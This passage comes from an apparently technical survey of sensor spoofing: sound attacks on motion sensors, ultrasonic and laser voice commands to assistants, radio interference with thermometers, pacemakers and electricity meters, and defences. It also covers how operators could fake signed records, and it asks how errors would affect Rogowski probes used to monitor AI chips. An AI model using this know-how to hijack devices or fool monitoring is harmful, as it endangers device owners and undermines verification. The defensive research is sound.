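The researchers tested 25 products, including scooters, robots, camera stabilizers, virtual reality equipment and phones. Sound affected 23 of them. The researchers could control 17, including all six phones, had slight control over two more, and could only disrupt the other four. One of these four was a soldering iron, which they repeatedly woke from sleep mode, heating its tip. They saw effects from up to 7.8 metres away, on a small balancing robot. They could control devices from about half the maximum distance with the loud-and-soft method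 and a third with switching.

| | Tested | Affected | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 15 gyroscope models | 7 | 10 cm | disturbed only |
| Trippel and colleagues | 20 accelerometer models | 17 | 10 cm | 15 open to control for seconds, 13 indefinitely |
| Tu and colleagues | 25 products | 23 | effects up to 7.8 m, control up to about half that | 17 controlled |

In most of their tests, Tu and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't see the sensor's readings. They watched how the product reacted, for example which way a scooter's wheels turned, and adjusted the sound by hand. The scooters' wheels were off the ground, and a rider's movements could have disrupted the attack.

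The attack is much easier for someone who can see the sensor's readings. In a test on a Huawei phone, an app read the gyroscope, which required no permission, and played ultrasound through the phone's own speaker. The app corrected for the drift automatically. It turned the heading in Google Maps by just over a full circle in 32 seconds and then turned it back.

Hiding real motion is harder than faking it. Trippel and colleagues put an accelerometer on a vibrating platform and found that its output was the real vibration plus the false one caused by sound. To make a moving device seem still, an operator would have to produce false motion exactly opposite to the real motion at every moment. None of these three studies attempted that. A loud enough tone could mask the real motion with noise, but a verifier would see the noise in the record.

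### Enclosures and analog filters

The simplest defense is to put something between the sensor and the sound. Son and colleagues tried a paper box, an acrylic panel, an aluminium plate and foam, and all worked about equally well. These barriers reduced the disturbance on a gyroscope's three axes by 76%, 84% and 40%. Tu and colleagues cite tests by Soobramaney and others on seven gyroscopes, in which 12 millimetres of fine metal-fibre cloth easily reduced the disturbance by 65%, and by 90% at best.

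Sound pressure in open air is inversely proportional to distance, so a 65% reduction would shrink an attack's range from 7.8 metres to about 2.7, and a 90% reduction to about 0.8. This would hinder a stranger across the street, but not an operator, who can press a speaker against the case or open it. Enclosures also take up space and trap heat. An ordinary product casing may offer little protection. Tu and colleagues affected an iPhone 5S from 5.6 metres away, three years after Son and colleagues had expected its compact casing to protect its gyroscope.

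Trippel and colleagues recommend an amplifier that can handle the full vibration and an analog filter that blocks everything above half the sampling rate. They expect the combination to stop both of their attacks but did not build and test it. Many of the sensors that Tu and colleagues looked up already had an analog filter, though it may have let too much through. Raising a sensor's natural frequency would make filtering easier, but it requires stiffer springs, which weaken the signal. The displacement for a given acceleration is *a/(2πf₀)²*, so doubling the natural frequency *f₀* cuts the signal to a quarter.

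### Randomized sampling

Aliasing produces a steady false reading only if the samples come at regular intervals. Trippel and colleagues therefore added a random delay of up to one cycle of the resonant vibration before each sample. Each sample then measures the mass at a random point in its swing, and the false part of the signal averages out over several readings. Real movement is much slower, so it barely changes during the delay.

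They also tried taking samples in pairs, half a vibration cycle apart. For a 2,000 Hz vibration, that gap is a quarter of a millisecond. The mass is displaced equally far in opposite directions in the two samples, so averaging them cancels the vibration. A real 3 Hz rocking motion changes by less than half a percent of its amplitude in that time, so averaging barely affects it.

Both methods weakened the false signals on the two accelerometers tested. However, neither removes the constant offset from an overloaded amplifier, because that offset is present no matter when the sample is taken. Both also require a converter that the device's software can trigger at any time, but 17 of the 20 accelerometer models had a digital output, with the converter inside the chip. Tu and colleagues add that irregular sampling makes measurements slightly less accurate and that these errors can accumulate.

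Random timing can harm drones. Jeong and colleagues fed false vibrations to PX4, a popular flight program, in a software-only simulation. In most cases the drone kept flying, because a digital filter removed signals above 30 Hz and the drone's controls responded only to those below about 5 Hz. When PX4 ran on a real flight controller, the simulated drone crashed every time.

The difference was *jitter*, small irregularities in the timing of the samples. The controller read its sensors every 4,000 microseconds on average, but the intervals varied with a standard deviation of 457 microseconds. A 5,000 Hz vibration completes a cycle in 200 microseconds, so a timing error of 100 microseconds turns a peak into a trough. Such errors scatter the false signal across many frequencies, including the low ones that the controls respond to. Jitter of 80 microseconds was enough to cause a crash with false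 gyroscope readings, and 6 microseconds was enough with false accelerometer readings. A real drone hovering at two metres also crashed when the researchers inserted false readings into its software, but it stayed up when they removed the effect of the jitter.

Randomized sampling adds such irregularities on purpose, and Jeong and colleagues found that it made disruption easier. Whether it is worth using depends on what the device does. A drone has to act on every reading immediately, so noise can make it crash. For a device that only records motion for a verifier, obvious noise is better than a false reading of a smooth turn.

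### Recovering the real motion

Jeong and colleagues' defense, UnRocker, is a neural network that removes the false vibration from the readings before the flight program uses them. They trained it on pairs of clean and disturbed readings from simulated flights. In one simulated test, it cut an accelerometer's typical error from 57 to 0.3 metres per second squared and a gyroscope's from 162 to 0.7 degrees per second. The smallest errors that had crashed both of their drone models were 35 metres per second squared for the accelerometer and 81 degrees per second for the gyroscope.

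The remaining errors were larger when the researchers shook a real sensor board by hand, at 2 metres per second squared and about 15 degrees per second, but still well below those levels. They added the false signal in software here too, because with real sound they would not have known the correct readings. The training also covered only vibrations at the resonant frequencies of that board's sensors. These results therefore don't show that the network could remove a constant offset from an overloaded amplifier.

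*Banshee* (2026), a study of cameras on motorized mounts, describes a simpler recovery method. The system detects an attack by comparing the gyroscope's readings with the movement visible in the images, then limits how fast the mount can turn. This lowered the attack's success rate.

### Newer sensors

Newer sensors are not reliably safer. Tu and colleagues tested six phones. The iPhones from 2012 and 2013 responded to sound from more than five metres away, and those from 2015 and 2016 from two metres at most, but a Huawei phone from 2016 responded at 7.7 metres. Jeong and colleagues measured the strongest false rotation they could produce in six InvenSense gyroscopes. It ranged from 23 to 144 degrees per second in four older models, and was 53 and 109 in two models from a later series.

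Acoustic attacks have continued to work on more recent products. *Siren Song* (2025) reports successful attacks on the accelerometers in virtual and augmented reality headsets, and *Banshee* used sound to make a tracking camera switch from one target to another. These results don't show how many of today's sensors are vulnerable. Smaller accelerometers could be more vulnerable, since most of those that resisted the sound in Trippel and colleagues' tests were physically larger than the ones that didn't.

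## Ultrasound and laser light that microphones record as speech

An attacker can use ultrasound (sound above about 20,000 Hz, the upper limit of human hearing) or a laser beam to make a microphone record a voice that nobody in the room can hear. Most of the research concerns voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which may carry out the inaudible commands.

### Inside a MEMS microphone

Phones and smart speakers mostly use MEMS microphones. Sound enters through a small hole and bends a thin membrane, the *diaphragm*, which sits beside a fixed plate. The two form a capacitor holding a nearly constant charge *Q*, and the voltage across it is

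*V = Qd/(εA)*

where *d* is the gap between them, *A* is their area and *ε* is a constant for air. When sound pressure changes the gap, the voltage changes with it. A chip next to the diaphragm turns this change into the microphone's output.

The microphone's signal passes through an amplifier and a filter, then reaches an analog-to-digital converter that typically takes 44,100 samples a second, enough to capture frequencies up to about 22,000 Hz. The filter is supposed to remove everything above the audible range, so a microphone should not be able to record a voice sent as ultrasound.

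### How ultrasound turns into speech

It can because the microphone and its amplifier have the same kind of squared term in their response as the thermometer's amplifier. If *s* is the incoming sound, the output is roughly *a₁s + a₂s²*. The attacker plays an ultrasonic tone, the *carrier*, whose loudness follows the waveform of the speech:

*s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πf_c t)*

Here *m(t)* is the speech and *f_c* is the frequency of the carrier. Squaring gives

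*s² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² cos(4πf_c t)*

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency, and the filter removes it along with the original ultrasound *a₁s*. What remains is

*a₂(½ + m + ½m²)*

The constant makes no sound, *m* is the speech, and *½m²* is a distortion.

Suppose the carrier is at 30,000 Hz and the "speech" is a steady whistle at 1,000 Hz. The transmitted sound contains 29,000, 30,000 and 31,000 Hz, all inaudible. Squaring produces the differences between these frequencies, 1,000 Hz and 2,000 Hz, with the second at most a quarter as strong as the first. The whistle is therefore at an audible frequency when it reaches the filter, and the filter lets it through.

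The square also explains why the range is short. In open air, doubling the distance halves the sound pressure at the microphone, which cuts the recorded speech to a quarter. An attacker can't simply turn up the volume, because the loudspeaker has the same flaw as the microphone and, at high power, produces a copy of the speech that people nearby hear.

### DolphinAttack and its successors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, tried ultrasonic voice commands on 16 kinds of device and seven speech recognition systems, and they worked on nearly all of them. A command counted as successful only if the device recognized every word. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from 1.75 metres away and an Amazon Echo from 1.65 metres, but most other phones accepted them only within 30 centimetres. An Audi's navigation system accepted one from 10 centimetres. The differences came mainly from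 the hardware, since iPhones running the same assistant gave very different results.

Background noise mattered too, especially for longer commands. The researchers played recorded noise around an Apple Watch while attacking it:

| Simulated place | "Hey Siri" recognized | "Turn on airplane mode" recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 100% | 100% |
| Café | 100% | 80% |
| Street | 90% | 30% |

Siri was supposed to wake only for its owner's voice. Researchers trained it on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, 35 of which woke it. Once awake, Siri accepted commands in any voice.

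Other groups extended the range. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal controlled an Android phone from three metres every time and an Amazon Echo from two metres in 80% of attempts. Roy and colleagues reached 7.6 metres in 2018 by dividing the speech among 61 small speakers, each playing a band of frequencies too narrow to make an audible sound. The longest range that Xiao and colleagues found in the literature is about 20 metres.

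Obstacles block ultrasound in air, but it also travels through solids. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, sent commands through a table to a phone lying on it. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which smears the speech. To compensate, their system estimates the distance to the phone and adjusts the command. It also imitates the owner's voice from about five seconds of recorded speech. The median success rate in waking the assistant was above 89.8% on six smartphones.

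### Commands sent by laser

A microphone is meant to respond only to sound, so an attack that uses light exploits a cross-field response. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recorded voice and aimed it at the hole where sound enters the microphone. The microphone's output was roughly proportional to the changes in brightness, so the attack needs no squaring.

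They tested 17 devices with four commands, such as "open the garage door", and counted a distance as successful only if the device recognized all four commands three times in a row. The weaker laser, which they used only on the most sensitive devices, was within the US legal limit for a laser pointer. The stronger one was twelve times as powerful. A plus sign means the corridor ended before the attack failed.

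| Device | Range with the weaker laser | Range with the stronger laser |
|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 110+ m | 50+ m |
| Echo Plus, first generation | 110+ m | 50+ m |
| EcoBee 4 thermostat | 70 m | 50+ m |
| Echo Dot, third generation | not tested | 50+ m |
| Google Home Mini | not tested | 20 m |
| iPad, sixth generation | not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | not tested | 10 m |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | not tested | 5 m |

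In these tests the microphones faced the laser. For a more realistic trial, the researchers put a Google Home upright near a fourth-floor office window and aimed the weaker laser from a bell tower 75 metres away. The device accepted the command through closed double glazing, although wind made the beam wobble that night.

The attacker needs a clear view of the device and has to hit the microphone's tiny opening, which took a telescope and a steady mount in the tests. This is feasible with a smart speaker on a windowsill but harder with phones and watches, which move around. The phones tested also needed much more light. A wide beam is easier to aim but spreads out quickly, and it worked only up to about 10 metres. The owner may also see the spot of light or hear the assistant reply. An infrared laser leaves no visible spot, but for safety the researchers tried one only at 30 centimetres.

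### Heat or electric current

Light could produce the false sound in two ways. In the *photoacoustic* effect, the diaphragm warms and cools as the laser brightens and dims, which makes it bend slightly. The diaphragm also heats the air inside the microphone, and the air expands and pushes on the diaphragm. In the *photoelectric* effect, light frees electrons in the chip's silicon, and the chip treats the resulting current as a signal from the diaphragm.

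Sugawara and colleagues opened one microphone and found that a laser beam produced a signal when it hit either the chip or the diaphragm. The signal was strongest when the beam hit the chip. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy eliminated that signal, but a beam on the diaphragm still produced one. The test didn't show which of these effects matters in an intact microphone, where light bounces around inside the case.

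Cyr, Sugawara and Fu, in *Why Lasers Inject Perceived Sound Into MEMS Microphones* (2021), separated the effects in four microphones whose makers had already covered the chips with epoxy. They changed one condition at a time:

- **Pitch.** Heating takes time, so a photoacoustic signal should be stronger for low notes, while a photoelectric one should be about equally strong at every pitch. With the beam on the diaphragm, low notes were much stronger, and there was a peak between 10,000 and 20,000 Hz, close to the diaphragm's natural frequency. With the beam on the chip, the response was nearly flat in three of the microphones.
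- **Color.** The diaphragm absorbs blue light better than red. For the same power, red light contains more photons and so should free more electrons. Two microphones responded more strongly to blue, as heating predicts. One showed little difference and the fourth had no clear pattern.
- **Air pressure.** Removing air should not affect a current in the chip. But the signal changed in all four microphones when the researchers pumped air out of the chamber. In three it became weaker, which suggests that heated air had been causing much of it. In the fourth it grew, probably because there was less air to slow the diaphragm's movement.

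They concluded that heat was the main cause. *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena* (Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of eight microphones, shows that the main cause depends on the light's wavelength. The tests began with an infrared laser at 1,470 nanometres. Light needs a wavelength below about 1,100 nanometres to free electrons in silicon, so this laser could act only through heat. In a near-vacuum there was little air to heat, so the remaining effect was the bending of the heated diaphragm. Letting the air back in added the effect of heated air, and switching to lasers with shorter wavelengths added an electric current from freed electrons.

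In seven of the eight microphones, blue light produced signals mainly by heating air. Infrared light with enough energy to free electrons passed through most of the diaphragms and reached the chip, despite the epoxy. In six microphones, it produced signals 2 to 100 times as strong as the photoacoustic ones. The 2021 conclusion therefore holds for blue light, which Sugawara and colleagues used in most of their tests, but not for infrared.

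### Traces in the recording

Both attacks distort the speech, and software can check for the distortion. With ultrasound, the term *½m²* adds tones at twice the original frequencies. Because the term is never negative, it also adds a slowly varying signal that follows the loudness of the speech.

Zhang and colleagues saw that injected recordings differed from ordinary ones between 500 and 1,000 Hz, and trained a simple classifier on ten recordings of "Hey Siri", half of them injected. It correctly classified the other 14 recordings. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a detector that is wrong one time in ten would still classify all 14 correctly almost a quarter of the time. The recordings were also all of synthetic voices saying the same two words.

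Laser-injected speech has too much bass, because the diaphragm has less time to warm and cool when the brightness changes quickly. In the model of Cyr and colleagues (2025), the temperature swings by

*T = I/(2πf·ρcL)*

where *I* is the absorbed light per unit of area, *f* is the pitch, and *ρ*, *c* and *L* are the diaphragm's density, heat capacity and thickness. A note at 1,000 Hz therefore causes a tenth of the swing of one at 100 Hz. In their measurements the electric current also produced weaker signals at high pitches, so this clue may survive a change of laser.

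Ali, Khuttan and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks*, built a detector based on this excess of low frequencies. They had 19 people read five commands aloud to a smart speaker's microphone, then injected recordings of the same people by laser, for 190 recordings in total. The detector classified 98% correctly when the same speakers appeared in training and testing, and 100% when the test speakers were not in the training data. A standard set of audio features did equally well, so the difference must have been easy to detect, at least with one type of microphone and one cheap laser.

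The detector did worse on recordings that mixed real and injected speech. When it classified these one second at a time, it was correct for about 80% of the seconds that contained only one kind of speech and 76% of all seconds. An attacker who changes one word in a real conversation would therefore be harder to catch than one who injects a whole command. Ali and colleagues also noticed that laser-injected speech lacks room echoes, but this is a weaker clue because the injected recording could already contain echoes.

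### Changes to the microphone

The obvious remedy for ultrasound is a microphone that doesn't respond to it. The iPhone 6 Plus came close in the DolphinAttack tests, where ultrasound could wake it only from two centimetres away and could not give it a command. A filter before the amplifier would also help, but such filters are hard to add to commercial microphones, according to *MetaGuardian* (2025), which proposes protecting voice assistants with materials structured to control sound.

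Liu and colleagues' defense works on existing phones. The phone's speaker continuously plays an ultrasonic signal that garbles ultrasonic commands but leaves spoken ones intelligible. It stopped more than 98% of attacks of three types. It only protects the phone while the owner leaves it running, so an operator who wanted a false recording would turn it off.

The best-supported design change against lasers is to block the straight path from the microphone's hole to its diaphragm. One of the four microphones in the 2021 study had no straight path from the hole to the center of its diaphragms, and its false signal was about ten times weaker than the others'. An attacker would need roughly ten times the change in brightness to produce an equally strong signal. A barrier has to block infrared as well as visible light, and it may also block some of the sound. A barrier that lets in some light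 can still be a problem, since Cyr and colleagues cite work in which reflected light was enough to affect the microphones in phones.

The Google Home Mini has cloth over its microphones, but the stronger laser still worked from 20 metres. It did not work from 27 metres. Sugawara and colleagues think thicker fabric could stop the attack, but they did not test it.

Most smart speakers have several microphones, so they could also detect a laser by comparing what each one records. A voice reaches all the microphones, while a narrow beam hits only one. The devices that Sugawara and colleagues tested evidently didn't make this comparison, because hitting a single microphone was enough for the attack to work. A beam wide enough to cover the whole device could defeat this check, although Cyr and colleagues suggest looking for differences in timing between the microphones' responses. They also propose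 putting a small light or temperature sensor inside the microphone, but neither team built these defenses.

### Signed recordings of words nobody spoke

Suppose a factory must give a spoken warning before it starts a dangerous machine, and a recorder in the control room signs its audio as proof. The operator could skip the warning and play an old recording through a loudspeaker. As with the photograph held up to a camera, the file would accurately record a staged scene. But the workers would hear the loudspeaker and could report it.

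An attacker could use ultrasound or a laser to make a microphone record a spoken warning that workers in the room would not hear. The recording's signature would still be valid, although no one had spoken. If the workers said there had been no warning, the signed file would contradict them.

A signed recording can also be missing words that people said. In the 2025 experiments, infrared light disabled two of the eight microphones, which recovered within a few seconds after the laser was switched off. Such a gap might look suspicious in the middle of a conversation, but it could easily pass for silence in a control room that is quiet most of the day.

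## Electromagnetic interference in wiring, amplifiers and electricity meters

The signal between a sensor and its converter is often a few thousandths of a volt, and the wire that carries it also picks up radio waves. An attacker can use these waves to change a reading without affecting the sensing element. Ordinary appliances can also cause large errors, as tests of household electricity meters have shown.

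### Wires as antennas

A radio wave pushes the electrons in a wire back and forth, which creates a voltage. A simple antenna responds most strongly when its length is about a quarter of the wavelength, so its best frequency is

*f = c/4L*

where *c* is the speed of light and *L* is the length. For 6 centimetres of wire, that is about 1.25 billion cycles per second.

*Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) tested this rule on real devices. A Bluetooth headset had a 6-centimetre path between its microphone and its amplifier, and the best frequency for injecting a signal was within about 6% of the prediction. For a sensor board with 15-centimetre wires, the rule was wrong by a factor of six, probably because the rest of the circuit also affects the response. An attacker therefore usually has to find the right frequency by experimenting on an identical device.

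Such small voltages mostly don't affect digital circuits. A processor that runs on 2 volts treats anything above 1 volt as a one, so a few extra millivolts change nothing. But in the warehouse thermometer, one extra millivolt at the amplifier's input would add 25 °C to the reading.

### How an amplifier turns a wave into a steady offset

As in the warehouse thermometer, the squared term in an amplifier's response turns a fast wave into a steady offset. Engineers call this effect *rectification*. If the wave on the wire is *v = A cos(2πft)*, the squared term is

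*a₂v² = a₂A² cos²(2πft) = ½a₂A² + ½a₂A² cos(4πft)*

because *cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ)*. The part that oscillates at twice the original frequency is easy to filter out, which leaves the constant *½a₂A²*.

The converter can also rectify a wave. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen explain that protective diodes at its input cut off any voltage below zero or above the supply voltage, which can shift the average voltage as an overloaded amplifier does.

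The offset is proportional to *A²*, and so to the power the wire receives. In open air, that power falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter. An error of 8 °C at one metre should therefore shrink to 2 °C at two metres and 0.5 °C at four.

### Microphones and pacemakers

Foo Kune and colleagues sent radio waves whose strength followed the waveform of a sound, and microphone circuits turned them back into that sound. From about a metre away, they made a webcam record a song clearly enough for Shazam, a music recognition service, to identify it. On a standard scale of speech intelligibility from 0 to 1, the injected audio averaged 0.72 on three devices, compared with 0.69 for real sound from a loudspeaker. The injected signal was probably slightly clearer because it bypassed the microphone's mechanical parts.

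The researchers also phoned a bank's automated service and entered a credit card number by injecting keypad tones into a headset. In another call, the person on the other end heard the injected speech clearly, with the caller's real voice as background noise.

Pacemakers were harder to attack because they filter out high-frequency waves. The researchers had to use low-frequency waves in the same range as the heart's own signals, and wires pick these waves up poorly. A pacemaker stimulates the heart only when it detects no heartbeat, so a false heartbeat can make it stop stimulating. In open air, this worked on all four cardiac devices tested, at distances between 0.68 and 1.57 metres. A false signal of a dangerous heart rhythm also made one defibrillator deliver a shock from 1.67 metres away.

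The human body gives considerable protection. The researchers couldn't stop the pacing when the devices and their leads were submerged in salt water. When the devices were in an artificial body with a working circulation, the researchers had to be within 8 centimetres of the leads to stop it. They concluded that there was no urgent risk to public health.

### Temperature sensors and an infant incubator

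In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues used rectification to control temperature readings with a transmitter about as powerful as a walkie-talkie. They lowered the reading of an unshielded thermocouple by 56 °C from three metres away and by 909 °C from ten centimetres. Other frequencies raised the reading in some circuits. From a metre away, they also made a shielded thermocouple's readings trace the word "HI".

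The square law is unreliable close to the transmitter. It predicts that the error at ten centimetres would be 900 times as large as the error at three metres, but the measured error was only 16 times as large. Part of the reason is that the offset grows more slowly as the received power increases, which the researchers confirmed by feeding interference directly into a test circuit.

They also tested ten complete products, including these six:

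| Product | Largest increase at 10 cm | Largest decrease at 10 cm | Farthest distance for a change of 0.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant incubator | 58.4 °C | 15.9 °C | 5.8 m (estimated) |
| Medical and laboratory thermometer | 37 °C | 22 °C | 3.4 m (estimated) |
| Laboratory oven | 42.4 °C | 2.8 °C | 3.3 m |
| Industrial thermal chamber | 3.35 °C | 2.88 °C | 0.3 m |
| 3D printer | 10 °C | none reported | 0.25 m |
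| General-purpose controller | more than 80.9 °C | none reported | 16.2 m (estimated) |

The estimates rely on the square law because the room was too small for a full test.

The incubator heats or cools its cabin to keep a baby's skin at a set temperature. If the skin reading is falsely low, it heats a baby who is already warm enough. In the tests, a transmitter 1.9 metres away caused a false low reading, and the cabin reached 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes. When the transmitter caused a false high reading from one metre away, the cabin cooled to 29 °C, about room temperature.

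No temperature alarm sounded in either case. The main alarm compares the skin reading with the set temperature, so it relies on the same false reading as the heater. A separate air sensor sets off an alarm only above 38.5 °C, and no alarm warns of a cold cabin. If the incubator had signed its skin readings, the record would have shown a normal temperature throughout.

### Interference through power and ground lines

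Interference can also reach a sensor circuit through its power supply. Tu and colleagues fed waves by wire into five points of a test circuit, three of them power lines, and got a steady offset from each. They cite an experiment in which interference entering through a phone's charging port affected its microphone. Xiao and colleagues cite another experiment in which signals on a power cable created false touches on a touchscreen.

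Current in the ground line can also distort a reading. A converter measures voltage relative to *ground*, a conductor that it usually shares with other parts of the device. An unrelated current of 40 milliamperes through a section of that conductor with 0.01 ohms of resistance produces 400 microvolts. Between the thermocouple and the amplifier, that voltage would look like a change of 10 °C. An operator who controls the power supply and everything else connected to it can cause such a current without going near the sensor.

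### Four ways to measure an electric current

Most current sensors measure the magnetic field that a current creates around its wire, so they can also respond to other magnetic fields.

| Sensor | How it works | What it measures | What can disturb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunt | the current flows through a small known resistor, and the instrument measures the voltage across it | steady and alternating current | interference with its very small voltage |
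| Current transformer | an alternating current induces a smaller one in a coil around a magnetic core | alternating current | a strong magnet or a direct current, which can saturate the core |
| Hall sensor | a magnetic field pushes moving charges to one side of a semiconductor, which creates a voltage | steady and alternating current | any outside magnetic field, including that of a permanent magnet |
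| Rogowski coil | a coil without a magnetic core surrounds the wire and produces a voltage when the current changes | changing current | changing fields, if the coil is uneven or has a gap; sudden jumps in current, if they overload its electronics |

A wire carrying 100 amperes has a magnetic field of 2 millitesla at a distance of one centimetre. If a magnet adds 1 millitesla in the same direction, a simple Hall sensor there reads 150 amperes, or 50 if the magnet is reversed. Two sensors on opposite sides of the wire can reduce this error, because the wire's field points in opposite directions at the two sensors, while a distant magnet's field is nearly the same at both. In a solar inverter, which uses current readings to control its output, a false reading can also change the real current.

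A motionless magnet has no effect on a Rogowski coil. The coil's voltage is proportional to *dI/dt*, the rate at which the current *I* changes, so the electronics must add up the voltage over time to recover the current. This makes them sensitive to sudden jumps.

### Household electricity meters

Older electricity meters have a rotating disc. Electronic meters repeatedly multiply the voltage by the measured current and add up the results. Some customers complained of higher bills after switching to electronic meters. In response, Leferink, Keyer and Melentjev compared nine electronic meters with a disc meter on the same circuit (*IEEE Electromagnetic Compatibility Magazine*, 2016).

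With a heater, or with 50 energy-saving and LED bulbs, every meter was accurate to within 3%. The researchers then added a dimmer, which blocks the current for part of each half-cycle of the mains voltage and then lets it through abruptly. When the dimmer blocked three-quarters of each half-cycle, the errors were large:

| Current sensor | Number of meters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogowski coil | 5 | 475% to 582% too high |
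| Hall sensor (one presumed) | 2 | 31% to 32% too low |
| Shunt (one presumed) | 2 | accurate to 6% too low |

The abrupt jumps in current seem to cause the errors. At a medium dimmer setting, a component that slowed the jumps to about an eighth of their speed brought all the errors back below 3%.

Suppose the current jumps by 1 ampere and then falls slowly to zero. A Rogowski coil produces a tall, short spike of voltage, followed by a long, low voltage of the opposite sign, and the two should cancel. If the electronics cut off half of the spike, the calculated current ends up at −0.5 amperes when the real current is zero. Leferink and colleagues suspect this kind of overload but couldn't confirm it, because the manufacturers don't publish details of their circuits.

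This explanation fits their measurements with a heater and a dimmer. The false current lasts until the next jump, half a cycle later, which reverses it. If the jumps come late in each half-cycle, the false current mostly has the same sign as the voltage, and the meter counts it as consumption. If the jumps come early, the signs mostly differ and the meter reads too low. One Rogowski meter read 14% too low when the dimmer blocked a quarter of each half-cycle, and 122% too high when it blocked three-quarters. The heater uses only about a tenth as much energy when strongly dimmed, so the error in energy was similar in both tests.

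The University of Twente, where Leferink works, estimated that at least 750,000 Dutch households had potentially inaccurate meters. The Dutch metrology institute confirmed the laboratory results. Critics objected that few homes combine a dimmer with bulbs that aren't meant for one. To answer them, van den Brom, van Leeuwen and colleagues recorded currents at homes, businesses and car chargers and reproduced them in the laboratory (*EMC Testing of Electricity Meters Using Real-World and Artificial Current Waveforms*, 2021).

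They tested 16 meters from six European countries. Some were still wrong by several hundred percent, including meters that had passed the existing interference tests. Other meters with Rogowski coils showed no serious error, so the coil alone doesn't explain the errors. The team agrees that the dimmed bulbs were an extreme case and found that currents recorded at real sites generally caused smaller errors than single appliances did.

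A meter error can make consumption look like production. The University of Twente's *Electromagnetic Interference on Static Electricity Meters* describes a Dutch home with no solar panels or other generator. After the residents put a remote-controlled switch on their television, the meter sometimes showed the house supplying up to 430 watts to the grid while the television was on. The switch contained a dimmer. The researchers reproduced the effect in their laboratory, where other dimmer settings made the meter read far too high.

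Nobody had touched this meter or aimed a transmitter at it. An operator can therefore influence a meter's errors by choosing what to connect to it, without breaking the seal.

Some proposals for monitoring AI chips also use Rogowski probes, because a chip's power use gives clues about what it is doing. None of these meter studies tested such a probe, and their error figures don't apply to one. A household meter measures mains current that reverses 100 times a second, while a chip runs on direct current that can rise and fall much faster. A Rogowski coil can't measure the steady part of that current. To judge a probe, a verifier would need tests of how its electronics handle sudden jumps in current and how strongly fields from neighbouring conductors affect it.

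### Changes to the meter standards

Europe had added a test for interference between 2,000 and 150,000 cycles per second in 2012, and an international version followed in 2014, according to *Standards for Electricity Meters* (2021) from NMi, a Dutch testing institute. The meter that seemed to generate power dated from 2017 and complied with the 2014 standard. *Overview of the project results*, from a European research project on these errors, explains that the steep edges of real appliance currents cause the fault, so a test with smooth waves can't reveal it.

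The 2020 edition of the international meter standard added tests with fast load changes and stronger magnets. It also tests dimmer-like currents at more points in the mains cycle, which is useful because a meter can read too low at one point and too high at another. Van den Brom and colleagues concluded in 2021 that existing standards missed the most disturbing currents, but they cite older editions of the meter standards, so their results don't show how well meters built to the 2020 edition perform. EURAMET's *European project helps tackling the need for improved smart meter test methods* reports that the researchers were working with standards bodies to add tests based on currents recorded at real sites.

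Since April 2025, manufacturers introducing a new meter in Europe have had to meet standards based on the 2020 edition, according to NMi's *Harmonised Standards for Electricity Meters* (2025). Certificates for older designs remain valid for ten years from their original date of issue, so those designs can stay on the market after the standards change.

### Shielding, differential wiring and filters

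A metal shield around a circuit weakens the waves that reach it. Foo Kune and colleagues coated a webcam with a conducting layer but left large holes for the lens, buttons, microphone and stand. Even with these holes, an attacker would have needed more than 10,000 times the power to get the same effect as without the coating. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a 10,000-fold increase in power is equivalent to moving the transmitter 100 times closer.

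Gaps in shielding matter more in some products. Tu and colleagues raised the reading of the laboratory oven in the table by 42.4 °C from ten centimetres away, even though the oven had metal panels and foil around most of the sensor's wire. Copper and aluminium also let steady magnetic fields through, so a shield that blocks radio waves won't necessarily protect a Hall sensor from a magnet.

*Differential wiring* carries the signal as the difference between two wires that run side by side. An outside wave affects both wires almost equally, so subtracting one voltage from the other removes most of the interference. On a pacemaker lead, this reduced the power of the injected signal by a factor of about 1,000. Some interference remained because the two conductors in the lead differ in length and shape.

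Subtraction may also happen too late to cancel the interference. Tu and colleagues cite research that found that the amplifiers commonly used with thermocouples rectify interference mainly in their input stages, before the subtraction. If those stages produce unequal offsets, the difference between them remains in the reading.

A filter in front of the amplifier can stop a fast wave before the amplifier rectifies it. Foo Kune and colleagues built one that reduced the power of their injected signal by a factor of more than 10,000. The false heartbeats got through because no filter can block interference at the same frequencies as the real signal.

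### Detecting injected energy

A device can also measure the interference around it. Foo Kune and colleagues propose a separate antenna or length of wire near the sensor that picks up only the interference. The device then calculates

*contamination = strength now / strength in quiet surroundings*

where strength is the root mean square of the voltage over a short period, such as a tenth of a second. In open air, false signals could stop pacing at a ratio of 2.1 or more. The team also used the extra antenna to estimate the false signal and subtract it from the reading. In one test, this removed most of a false heartbeat after a brief period of adjustment.

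A pacemaker can also check the signal by sending a weak pulse within about 200 milliseconds after a heartbeat, while heart muscle can't contract again. If it detects another beat straight after the pulse, something is wrong with the signal. The researchers tried this only on a computer model of the heart.

Tu and colleagues designed a similar detector for temperature sensors. It looks for interference at the frequencies the circuit is vulnerable to, and the device's software can use the result to judge how much to trust a reading. If the device also signed that result, a remote verifier could see which readings were suspect.

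These detectors work best against an outsider with a transmitter. An operator can wire a voltage source directly to the sensor's input, which might radiate too little for the extra antenna to detect. Zhang and Rasmussen's method of switching the sensor off at secret moments could still detect the added voltage, unless the operator's equipment can follow the switching. A magnet beside a Hall sensor emits no radio waves, so detecting it requires a separate magnetic sensor.

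## Detecting false signals in hardware and by comparing sensors

An extra antenna can detect radio interference, but not a magnet or a laser. Two other methods look for contradictions and don't depend on the kind of interference. Physical challenge-response tests whether a signal comes from an active sensor's own emitter. The other method compares sensors that should agree.

### Switching the emission off at random

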